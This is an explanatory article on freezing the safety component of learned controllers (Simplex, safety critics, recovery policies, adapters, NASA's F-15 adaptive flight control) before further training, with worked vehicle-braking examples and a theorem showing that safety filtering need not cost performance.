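# Freezing the safety part of a learned controller before optimising its performance

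## What is frozen, what keeps learning, and why separate them?

A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, that chooses a machine's actions based on training rather than rules written by an engineer. It may steer a robot arm, a drone or a vehicle. Operators want the controller to keep getting better at its job after the machine enters service, but training that improves its performance can damage the behaviour that prevents accidents. Staged training is one response to this problem. Engineers first train and validate the safety behaviour, then freeze it by excluding its parameters from all further training. Only the rest of the controller keeps learning.

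### Parameters, rewards and fine-tuning

The parameters, or weights, of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. The network uses them to turn sensor readings into a command through multiplication and addition. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a very small neural network to balance a pole on a motor-driven arm. It takes four numbers (two angles and their rates of change) and returns a single motor command. It has 128 intermediate units, with 512 weights on the way in, 128 on the way out and 129 added constants. That makes 769 parameters in all, compared with billions in large robot models.

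In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct commands. The controller acts, a reward formula scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected sum J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where θ is the set of all parameters, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

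The same group also trained a small rover to drive down a corridor. Its reward at each step was the distance gained towards the goal, minus 1, with a further 300 for arriving and a penalty of 100 for a collision. The reward accounts for safety only by deducting points, as it does for delay. Ignoring the discount, a rover that stands still for 100 steps (ten seconds) loses as many points as one that hits the wall. The group did not try to tune the reward for good driving, because fixed rules outside the network were there to prevent collisions.

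Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, on a new task or in a new setting. It takes much less work than training a new network from scratch, and it lets a controller trained in simulation adjust to the real machine.

### Why fine-tuning can erase a behaviour

A network's behaviours share weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights to raise the score in the situations that the training data contain, without accounting for the effect on other situations. The resulting loss of old abilities is known as catastrophic forgetting, and research on it goes back to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen.

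In reinforcement learning, the controller's own actions also determine which situations it encounters. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated robot arm that can already pick up and place an object but now has to open a drawer first. Until it can open the drawer, it never reaches the object, and it loses the old skill before it learns the new one. In a related test, the arm's success rate at pushing an object around a wall had dropped to zero after 100,000 training steps. Emergency braking seems especially vulnerable to this kind of forgetting, since a controller that drives well seldom needs to do it.

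In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured the loss of safe behaviour in Frozen Lake, a toy world in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. They took a network that crossed one layout safely every time and fine-tuned it on a second layout, which it then solved every time. Back on the first layout, the network still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where some move leads into a hole. But only 10% of its runs avoided the holes, because one wrong move on the usual route is enough to fall in. This happened even though one of the network's inputs identified the layout.

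A standard remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights on which the old behaviour most depends. It raised the share of safe runs to 60%. In a second toy world, fine-tuning produced unsafe choices in 7% of the critical states even though every test run stayed safe, so test runs alone would not have revealed the damage.

Grid worlds are very different from real robots, and researchers disagree about whether large modern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, forget this badly. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught one such model five tasks in a row on real robot arms. The model scored 100 and 97.5 on the first two tasks when it learned each alone, but only 20 and 0 at the end of the sequence. Mixing stored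 demonstrations of the old tasks into the new training almost eliminated the forgetting, but this works only if the operator still has the old data.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (*Simple Recipe Works*, 2026) found nearly the opposite in simulation. Their models lost about one percentage point or less on earlier tasks, and on one benchmark they improved. The result depended on combining a large pre-trained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and a small trainable add-on in place of full retraining. Forgetting rose significantly when the group removed any one of these.

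Part of the disagreement probably comes from the training method. Zhu and colleagues trained their model to imitate demonstrations, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) showed in *RL's Razor* that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning at equal success on the new task. In their experiments, a model forgot more the further its choices on the new task moved from those of the original model, and reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

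These robot studies show that forgetting is not inevitable, but they measure average success on tasks. As Frozen Lake shows, a controller can keep most of its safe choices and still lose the one that mattered, and an average can hide that loss. Training that has nothing to do with safety can also erase safe behaviour. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites work in which even harmless fine-tuning removed the safety guardrails of language models.

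### A vehicle that needs 25 metres

For example, suppose a vehicle travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it at a constant a = 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m. A fixed rule applies full braking as soon as the gap to an obstacle ahead shrinks to that distance. At all other times, a learned task policy, the part of the controller trained to do the job well, chooses the speed. Its reward favours short journeys.

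Now suppose one network did both jobs, and months of fine-tuning on mostly clear roads moved its braking point from 25 m to 20 m. The vehicle would still brake hard at every obstacle, but it would hit a stationary one at √(400 − 2·8·20) ≈ 9 m/s (about 32 km/h), nearly half its initial speed.

Nesti and colleagues' rover is a working version of the safer design. Its network proposes a speed, and separate software monitors the distances from a laser scanner. The software caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three zones around an obstacle and at 1 m/s in the next. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a human operator acknowledges the stop. The group found these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They checked the forward zones by driving the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front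 of it, the stop came within one 100-millisecond scan. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover began to weave, but the software slowed it near the walls and it finished the course without hitting anything.

### Three places to put the frozen part

The rover's zones are an example of a *separate safety filter*. The task policy proposes an action, and the filter either lets it through or replaces it with one from a fallback policy. The filter can be a formula such as v²/2a. It can also be a trained network, in which case freezing means that its weights no longer change. Because that network is separate from the task policy, training the task policy cannot overwrite it. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a learned model of the world predicts the danger over the next few steps, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the prediction exceeds a threshold. The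 task policy continues to learn.

Putting safety and task performance in separate modules does not by itself freeze either one. *FAITH* (2026) separates them so that no safety term competes with the task reward, but its safety filter keeps learning from stored experience alongside the task policy. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a filter can also mask forgetting. The task policy may have stopped avoiding unsafe actions without anyone noticing, which leaves no backup if the filter fails.

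A *frozen base with an adapter* is different, though both use the word "frozen". Engineers keep the original weights W₀ of a large network fixed and train a small addition, so that the network computes with W = W₀ + BA. The matrices B and A are narrow, so there are far fewer numbers to train. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Hu and colleagues used this kind of adapter.

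W₀ usually holds a basic skill, such as grasping or following instructions, and not necessarily a safety component. Even if the base network brakes at 25 m, adding the adapter can move the braking point to 20 m without changing any number in W₀. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* cites evidence that adapters of this kind sometimes degrade earlier abilities about as much as full fine-tuning. Engineers can restore the old behaviour after an accident by removing the adapter, but this is less useful while the accident is happening.

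The last option is to *lock selected weights inside one network* by finding the ones that produce the braking, freezing them, and training the others. But a weight only multiplies whatever reaches it from earlier layers. If a locked weight turns the signal "obstacle at 25 m" into a braking command, and an unlocked layer before it stops producing that signal, the locked weight can no longer trigger braking. Of the three arrangements, only the separate filter keeps the whole path from sensor to intervention unchanged by later training, and only if it reads the sensors itself and shares no trainable layers with the task policy.

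### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding an improvable controller with a fixed one predates deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described it under the name Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They were addressing a problem in factories, where people were afraid to change the software. In one of their anecdotes, a research department had found a way to raise a plant's yield, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the code had stopped production.

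The usual protection, having several identical computers vote on each output, did not help. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

Instead of identical copies, Simplex uses a simple, trusted controller and a complex one that nobody fully trusts. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still bring it back to safety. To demonstrate this, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance a pendulum and invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into its control program while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but never make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the scheme to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

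Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. One sorting program is slow but has been proved correct, and another is fast but unproved. The fast program can rearrange the list but can't add, delete or alter anything in it. An easy check then shows whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time, the slow program is used instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

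A steering or throttle command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is *correct*. It is enough, Sha argues, to know that the state it leads to is still within the margin of stability, and to reject any command that might lead outside. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the exact condition. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states for ever, and all of these states must satisfy the safety constraints. For the vehicle they are the states in which the gap ahead is at least v²/2a. Since a computer checks only at intervals, the switch has to come a little early. With a check every tenth of a second, a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 2 m between checks, so a practical rule would brake at about 27 m. (The bare figure of 25 m ignores such delays.)

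Aircraft divide control in the same way. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the much older 747. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, has an even simpler fallback, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

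*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applied the Simplex scheme to learned controllers. Its complex controller is a neural network that keeps training by reinforcement learning, with a verified baseline controller ready to take over. In staged training, the guard is often a neural network too. Unlike a stopping-distance formula or a roll-and-pull manoeuvre, such a guard is generally too complex to analyse completely, so confidence in it rests largely on testing.

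### Validate once, improve often

Separating the guard from the task policy is attractive partly because it saves the expense of repeated testing. When one network does everything, any update may have disturbed the braking, so the safety tests have to be run again. If the guard is frozen, its tests should still be valid after a hundred updates to the task policy. Sha claims that the sorting system is provably correct in the same way, whatever new sorting program is used, and even if a human does the sorting by hand.

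That saving depends on two claims. One is that the locked part stays the same. Sha calls the corresponding requirement protection, meaning that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component. Excluding weights from training is only part of this, because a faulty program can overwrite another program's memory, and somebody can install the wrong file. To meet this requirement, Nesti and colleagues ran the rover's network and its safety software in two isolated virtual machines, each with its own processors and memory, and cut the safety side off from the internet.

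The other claim, that an unchanged guard keeps protecting, depends on the guard's assumptions staying true. Sha's guarantee holds "under a given fault model", meaning for the kinds of failure the designers listed beforehand, and the original list covered software. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha later acknowledged that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, and that the original Simplex design may then not work. The braking rule, for example, uses v²/2a with a set to 8 m/s². If the brakes wear until they deliver only 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 33 m to stop, but the unchanged rule still waits until 25 m to brake.

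## How is a controller trained in two stages?

A machine can stop behaving as its fixed controller assumes. Worn brakes are a mild example, and a jammed tail surface on a fighter aircraft is a much more serious one. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tried to handle such failures with a neural network that learned the aircraft's new behaviour in flight. The engineers introduced learning gradually, flying first with a trained network that could no longer change, then with a learning network whose output went only to recorders, and finally with learning networks that helped to fly the aircraft.

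### NASA's F-15 programme

The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so every movement went through software. Its first network learned from wind-tunnel data how strongly the aircraft responds to its control surfaces and to the airflow at a given speed and angle. A conventional algorithm used those figures to calculate the steering commands. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) describes the network as "fixed throughout the flight" and reports that 15 flights in 1999 validated the parts of the system that did not learn.

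Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, reports that engineers had trained the frozen network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones. They realised this only after the 1999 flights, and it explained why the aircraft had handled poorly in pitch. NASA nevertheless lists "correct online stability data" among the things those flights demonstrated. Freezing a network also preserves its errors, and this one went unnoticed through 15 validation flights. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team deliberately left the network uncorrected to see whether a learning system could find the fault.

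In the summer of 2003, the aircraft carried a second network, which learned from the difference between the frozen figures and estimates made in flight. Onboard equipment recorded its corrections and transmitted them to the ground but never passed them to the controller, so the engineers could study what the network would have done without letting it affect the flight. During a 15-second automated manoeuvre, it began to correct the frozen figures after about four seconds. One figure, for the effect of the angle of attack on pitching, was off by more than half. When the engineers added the corrections to a simulator, the predicted handling improved from the second-best to the best of three standard grades.

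By early 2006, learning networks were helping to control an aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a new design in which a fixed controller calculated commands from a simplified model of the aircraft, and three small networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. Each correction was a weighted sum of signals such as the pilot's command and the current error, and the software could adjust the weights 80 times a second.

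The engineers limited this learning by capping the weights and adding dead zones, which stopped small errors from changing the networks. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

For the test, software held the left tail surface still while two pilots flew in formation. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the pilots rated the undamaged aircraft's handling 2 or 3. With the simulated failure and no learning by the networks, one pilot's first ratings were 6 and 5. The pilots soon learned to compensate, and later ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so the networks had little left to improve.

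With learning switched on, the aircraft responded better in pitch, and in one case the unwanted roll caused by pitch commands fell by about 30%. But one pilot experienced a side-to-side oscillation at two of the three failure settings and rated the sideways handling 7. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. In their model, a larger value for another weight restored a normal roll response, but that weight hardly changed. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was intended to prevent harmful learning, even while the aircraft was oscillating.

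The aircraft also needed protection from the networks, which ran on a single processor with no backup. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how the engineers prepared an improved version of the system for the worst case, a sudden and sustained extreme command. Their original safety software disconnected the network when the aircraft exceeded a limit, such as one on acceleration. In a simulated failure, the software reacted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

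The replacement, a "floating limiter", monitored the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It placed a slowly moving window around the command. The network could make rapid corrections inside the window, but a command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then held the command back and signalled the network to stop learning. If a pitch command kept pushing for another tenth of a second, the conventional control laws took over. This kept the peak to about 2.3 g. However, the limiter was sometimes too strict, and in a few simulated cases it disconnected the network almost as soon as the network was engaged.

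### Learning a safety critic first

NASA's engineers could write their limiter by hand because they knew what loads the airframe and pilot could take. It is much harder to write down which combinations of joint angles and speeds will make a four-legged robot fall, although anyone can tell when it has fallen. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses that easily recognised outcome to train the safety component as well. Later methods reuse the central equation of its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning).

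The designer supplies only a failure indicator I(s), which equals 1 if the machine has failed in state s and 0 if it has not. The first stage takes place somewhere failure is cheap, such as a simulator. There the robot practises an easy version of its task and sometimes fails, while a separate network, the safety critic, learns to estimate how risky each action is. Its estimate Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s, should satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines the risk now in terms of the risk one step later:

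Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If the machine has already failed, the risk is 1. Otherwise, it is the average risk at the next step multiplied by a discount γ less than 1. Training compares the two sides of the equation for each recorded step and adjusts the critic to reduce the difference. The high risk at a fall gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it.

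Because of the discount, Q depends on how soon a failure would happen as well as how probable it is. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues set γ to 0.7 and the highest acceptable risk, ε, to 0.1. A failure certain to happen in six steps then has a value of 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, which is above the threshold, while one certain to happen in seven steps has a value of 0.08, which is acceptable.

This works if the robot can avoid failure within six steps. The vehicle in the braking example could not, because it needs 25 m to stop and, at 20 m/s with ten checks a second, six steps cover only 12 m. With γ = 0.95, the critic would respond to an inevitable collision up to 44 steps (4.4 seconds) ahead, which is longer than the 2.5 seconds the vehicle takes to stop. The discount is therefore a safety setting, just as the threshold is. The group tuned both during the first stage because experimenting with them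 on the real task would be unsafe.

The risk of an action also depends on what the robot does next, so even a careful step looks dangerous if the robot always flails afterwards. To keep the critic from becoming too pessimistic, the group trained it on recent runs in which the critic was already screening out risky actions.

That screening is called masking. If π(a|s) is the probability that the task policy chooses action a in state s, the masked policy is

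π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The software draws several candidate actions from the task policy, discards those whose risk exceeds the threshold and picks one of the rest. If none is acceptable, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the attempt.

In the second stage, the robot learns a harder task with the mask switched on. Training maximises the sum of the task reward, ν(ε − Q), and a term weighted by α that keeps the behaviour varied. The multiplier ν sets how heavily risk is penalised, and it rises when the risk Q of the proposed actions exceeds the threshold ε. The task policy thus learns to propose acceptable actions instead of relying entirely on the mask.

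The published fine-tuning algorithm updates the task policy and the two multipliers but not the critic, so it is a form of staged training. The rest of the paper is less clear about whether the critic stays fixed. Its related-work section describes a safety layer that "can adapt in parallel with a fine-tuned policy", and an appendix reports that training the critic online significantly increased reward during fine-tuning because the critic became less pessimistic.

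Srinivasan and colleagues prove that no policy tried during fine-tuning will exceed the permitted risk, provided that four assumptions hold:

1. The critic's estimates are correct for every state and action that the machine experiences.
2. If an action can lead directly to a failure, it does so with a probability greater than ε.
3. The data from the first stage cover all the states and actions that occur in the second.
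4. In every state that is not a failure, some action can lead to another state that is not a failure.

The proof relies on these assumptions, but the experiments did not impose them. A trained network will not be correct everywhere. Complete coverage is also hard to achieve, since fine-tuning is meant to make the machine do things it has not done before.

The assumption that a safe action always exists guarantees less than it seems to. A vehicle 20 m from a wall at 20 m/s will not crash in the next tenth of a second, but it can no longer stop in time. The appendix makes clear that the method needs an available action whose estimated risk is below ε.

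Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in simulation on three tasks. In the first, the robot could reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. It fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. It took the long way with ε at 0.05 and the bridge with ε at 0.2.

In the second task, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 m/s had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time during learning, while a robot trained without the critic fell about three times as often. In the third task, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in the first stage. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but ordinary reinforcement learning did better at the task.

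These results support the order of training but not the guarantee, because the robot still fell 5% of the time. Its speed also increased by only a third.

### Adding a recovery policy

SQRL can choose only from actions that the task policy proposes. If that policy has never learned to regain its balance, even the least risky candidate may be poor. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) added a second policy, trained only to reduce risk, which takes over whenever the critic's estimate for the proposed action exceeds the threshold. They first trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded failures, which can come from supervised demonstrations or from accidents during other tasks.

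Switching between two policies complicates learning. Suppose the task policy proposes driving towards a wall, and the recovery policy reverses instead. If the training data contain only the reversing action, the task policy gets no feedback on its own proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore records the *proposed* action with what happened. In the data, driving towards the wall now moves the robot backwards, so the task policy can learn that proposing it has no benefit.

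Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by how well they balanced task successes against safety violations. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next-best method in simulation, and 3 times better on a physical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. However, Recovery RL keeps updating the critic and the recovery policy after every step, so validating them once would not be enough.

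In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) completed the safety training before starting on the task. A simulated robot first moves at random while a critic learns which actions lead to danger. A recovery policy then learns to choose actions that the critic rates as safe. Finally, the task policy learns under the supervision of the critic and the recovery policy. Random movement explores widely, but it also risks the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues had tried to avoid.

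The group found that the task policy and the recovery policy could work against each other. If an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, the task policy drove the robot forward and the recovery policy drove it back, so it moved back and forth at the edge of the danger zone. This could happen even after training. To fix this, they gave the task policy an extra reward in risky states for proposing actions close to the recovery policy's, so the recovery policy helped train the task policy as well as overriding it. This significantly reduced the number of violations.

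A more recent system gives another reason to keep the safety component unchanged. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter for each robot against an opponent that tried to make it fail, with no reward for scoring. The robots then learned to play with their filters switched on and kept the same filters afterwards.

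Because the filter is present throughout the second stage, the task policy learns how the filter responds to its proposed actions. It can develop feints and turns that work within the filter's limits. In simulation, the method won more often than eight others that trained a single policy for both safety and success. When a real robot played against a human, policies trained by some of those other methods ran off the field, collided with the person or fell over. The advantage depends on using the same filter in training and in use, so replacing the filter later, even with a better one, could disrupt a task policy that has adapted to the old one.

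### Freezing a skill and a fallback together

The methods so far freeze only the safety component, if anything, and let the whole task policy learn. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, also froze the task policy's original weights. They wanted a four-legged robot that had learned to trot and jump in one simulator to adjust to different physics without falling over too often. They added a trainable adapter, BA, to each layer's frozen weights, W₀, so that an input x gives

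h = W₀x + BAx.

The group used adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, which cut the number of trainable parameters by about 99%. Each adapter computes one weighted sum of the inputs and uses it to scale one pattern of changes to the outputs. B starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly as it did before. Adapters of rank 2, 4 and 8 learned more slowly and performed no better in the end.

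The robot's behaviour can still change when W₀ is frozen, so safety depends on a separate filter that monitors quantities such as the robot's tilt. If the filter predicts that the robot will exceed the limits, a recovery policy takes over and returns it to a stable standing position. The group trained this policy in simulation with varying weights, friction and pushes, and used the same one for both trotting and jumping.

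They counted falls and other mechanical failures during fine-tuning, averaged over four runs:

| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning, no fallback | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with fallback | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL (adapter with fallback) | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The paper's text does not match its table. The text gives 27 failures instead of 17.5 for jumping with full fine-tuning and a fallback, and none for SLowRL. Daneshmand and colleagues also do not state whether the failures happened in simulation or on the real robot. Their hardware section covers only jumping, so the trotting figures almost certainly come from simulation, and the jumping figures probably do too.

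According to the table, the fallback alone prevented about half the failures in trotting and three-quarters in jumping. Replacing full fine-tuning with an adapter prevented most of the remaining failures. The group did not test the adapter without the fallback, so it is unclear how much a small adapter protects by itself. They also deliberately started with a fragile policy, which probably made full fine-tuning look worse than it would have with a sturdier one.

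The adapter also helped with the task. On the real robot, an hour of training with SLowRL raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the fallback levelled off near −15.

Unlike SQRL, the system relies on people to define the safe region. Daneshmand and colleagues report that learning this region purely in simulation was often ineffective, because the boundaries did not match those of the physical robot. A safety critic that is trained in simulation and then frozen may therefore be inaccurate from the start on a real machine.

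### Training the filter last

Engineers can also reverse the order by training the task policy first, freezing it and then training a safety filter on top. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot hand with 16 joints in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*. The hand had to move a lightbulb, a knife, a wineglass or a rubber duck into a requested position without dropping it.

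The filter receives the task policy's proposed action and adds a correction δ, which is a list of 16 numbers. At each step until a drop, its training reward is

r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16),

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared corrections. A step with no correction earns 1, a step with a large correction earns less, and a drop ends the attempt. The filter does best if it keeps hold of the object while interfering as little as possible. The weight w sets the price of interfering. Because the group trained the filter with many values of w, an operator can change how cautious it is without training it again.

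One reason for this order was convenience. Making the task policy more careful would have meant changing the penalty for drops and repeating 28 to 30 hours of training for most objects, possibly several times, whereas training a filter took about four hours.

On the real hand, the group attempted 4,800 goals, half of them with the filter. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46 and goals reached from 71.8% to 66.7%. Most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass, whose position the wrist-camera system often misjudged. Excluding the wineglass, drops fell from 37 to 6.

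Small, continuous corrections suited this task. Many drops came without warning, when an object in an apparently stable grip slipped after a barely visible finger movement. A filter that switches to a fallback only when a critic predicts danger has little time to act in such cases. In simulation with the rubber duck, a switching filter reduced the share of goals that ended in a drop only from 9.1% to 8.2%, while the correcting filter reduced it to 4.5%. The switching filter also reached fewer goals.

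The correcting filter lowered the hand's success rate on longer, unfamiliar jobs, such as picking up the rubber duck from a table and placing it upright. The hand succeeded in 7 out of 10 attempts without the filter and 3 out of 10 with it. Neither the filter nor the task policy had been trained for these jobs, and the group could not tell exactly why the filter made things worse.

Training the filter last makes sense when the task policy is finished, took a lot of resources to train and learned in a simulator, where failures did no harm. Training can then focus on the mistakes that this policy makes. But Chuang and colleagues had to train a separate filter for each object and each task policy. If the task policy changes, the filter will receive proposals unlike those it trained on, and engineers may need to retrain and revalidate it.

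Training the safety component first is better when the machine will learn in the real world, because the protection must exist before risky experiments begin. It also suits a controller that will be updated often or perform several tasks, provided the safety component has not learned to depend on one version of the task policy. SLowRL's recovery policy meets that condition for trotting and jumping because it only returns the robot to a stable stance.

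## Does fixing the safety part first cost performance?

Freezing a safety filter before task training need not reduce performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that the task policy can do as well as any safe policy if the filter blocks only truly unsafe actions and the policy trains with the filter on. Researchers have often assumed that filtering reduces performance, because a frozen filter cannot adapt when the policy later finds a faster way to do the job. Real filters are less precise than the proof requires, and leaving the filter out of training can reduce performance substantially.

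### Repeated overrides

When a task policy keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects, the machine can move back and forth at the edge of the safe region, which engineers call chattering. Wang, Yuan and Ren's robot did this.

A common type of filter replaces an unsafe proposed action with the nearest safe one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, pointed out that this keeps the machine safe but may not give the best safe behaviour if the replacement isn't accounted for in training.

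Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give an extreme example from a simulated car park. The task policy at first favoured the parking spaces on the right, but a wall blocked the way to them in half of the 100 test layouts. A standard filter that looked two seconds ahead kept the car from hitting the wall, but the car did not reach a space in any of those 50 layouts. It could have parked on the left, but the filter only computed the smallest correction to the policy's preferred route. Jun and Joa's filter evaluates all four candidate routes together, and with it the car reached a space in 99 of the 100 layouts.

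They also derived an upper limit on how much a filter can reduce the total reward: √2·γA√δ/(1 − γ)². Here A is the most that a single action can gain or lose, and δ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's choices in the worst case. With γ = 0.99, the number multiplying A√δ is about 14,000, so the limit is of little use unless even the largest corrections are tiny.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the loss of performance with small drones. In simulation, a drone followed a figure-eight whose outer edges lay slightly outside the permitted area, and it could earn up to 250 points. Policies trained without a filter averaged 222 points when flown without one, but only 200 with the filter on. Policies trained with the filter averaged 214. Their training also penalised large corrections and started every attempt from a safe position,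 so the improvement may not be due to the filter alone. Some of the remaining 8-point gap probably comes from staying inside the limits, which any safe controller would have to do.

On a real drone, the same training raised the score from 264 to 316 out of 375. But policies that trained without a filter and lost points for breaking the limits scored 312. In this easier test, a policy could get most of the benefit just by learning where the limits were.

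Training with a filter can also make a policy dependent on it. When the group switched the filter off in simulation, the policies that had scored 214 dropped to 31. Policies trained with a correction penalty ten times as heavy averaged 211 whether the filter was on or off, although they still broke the limits when it was off.

### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues start from a set of failure states that the machine must never enter, such as collisions. The *maximal safe set*, Ω*, is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. In a state s in Ω*, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in Ω*.

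For the vehicle, these are again the states where the gap is at least v²/2a. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* derives this set as the largest safe set for a car driving at a wall.

A *perfect filter*, φ, turns a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The *filtered decision problem* has the same task and rewards as the original, but the machine carries out the filtered action φ(s, a) instead of a. The task policy needs no information about the filter, because the filter is part of its environment. For example, pressing the accelerator when too close to a wall makes the vehicle brake.

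The theorem makes three claims:

1. Learning is safe. Whatever the task policy tries during training, the machine never leaves Ω*.
2. Learning still converges. If an algorithm is guaranteed to settle on a solution in ordinary decision problems, it also does so in the filtered one.
3. Filtering costs nothing in the long run. If a policy comes within some margin of the best possible return in the filtered problem, then running it through the same filter comes within that margin of the best *safe* policy in the original problem.

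Safety follows step by step. The machine starts inside Ω*, and the filter allows only actions that keep it there.

The standard proofs that the task policy converges require an environment whose rules do not change. Freezing the filter meets this requirement as long as the machine itself doesn't change, whereas a filter that went on learning would keep changing the rules.

To show that filtering costs nothing, Oh and colleagues compare the equations for the best achievable value, V, in each problem. In the filtered problem, the policy can propose anything:

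V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

In the original problem, a safe policy can choose only safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

A perfect filter never lets an unsafe action through, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set of executed actions. Each equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal.

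The theorem measures the performance loss from filtering against the best *safe* policy, so it excludes any time a vehicle might save on some journeys by ignoring obstacles.

### Braking at 25 metres or at 40

At 20 m/s, braking 25 m from the obstacle rules out no safe alternative, because a driver who braked any later would hit it.

Now suppose the engineers cautiously assume that the brakes deliver only 5 m/s² instead of 8. The filter then intervenes 400/10 = 40 m before an obstacle. A vehicle following this rule takes 4 seconds to cover those 40 m. Under the exact rule, it would drive the first 15 m at full speed and then brake hard, taking 3.25 seconds. On a winding road where the vehicle can see only 25 m ahead, the cautious rule limits it to √(2·5·25) ≈ 16 m/s instead of 20. More task training cannot recover this loss, because the policy can only find the best behaviour the filter allows.

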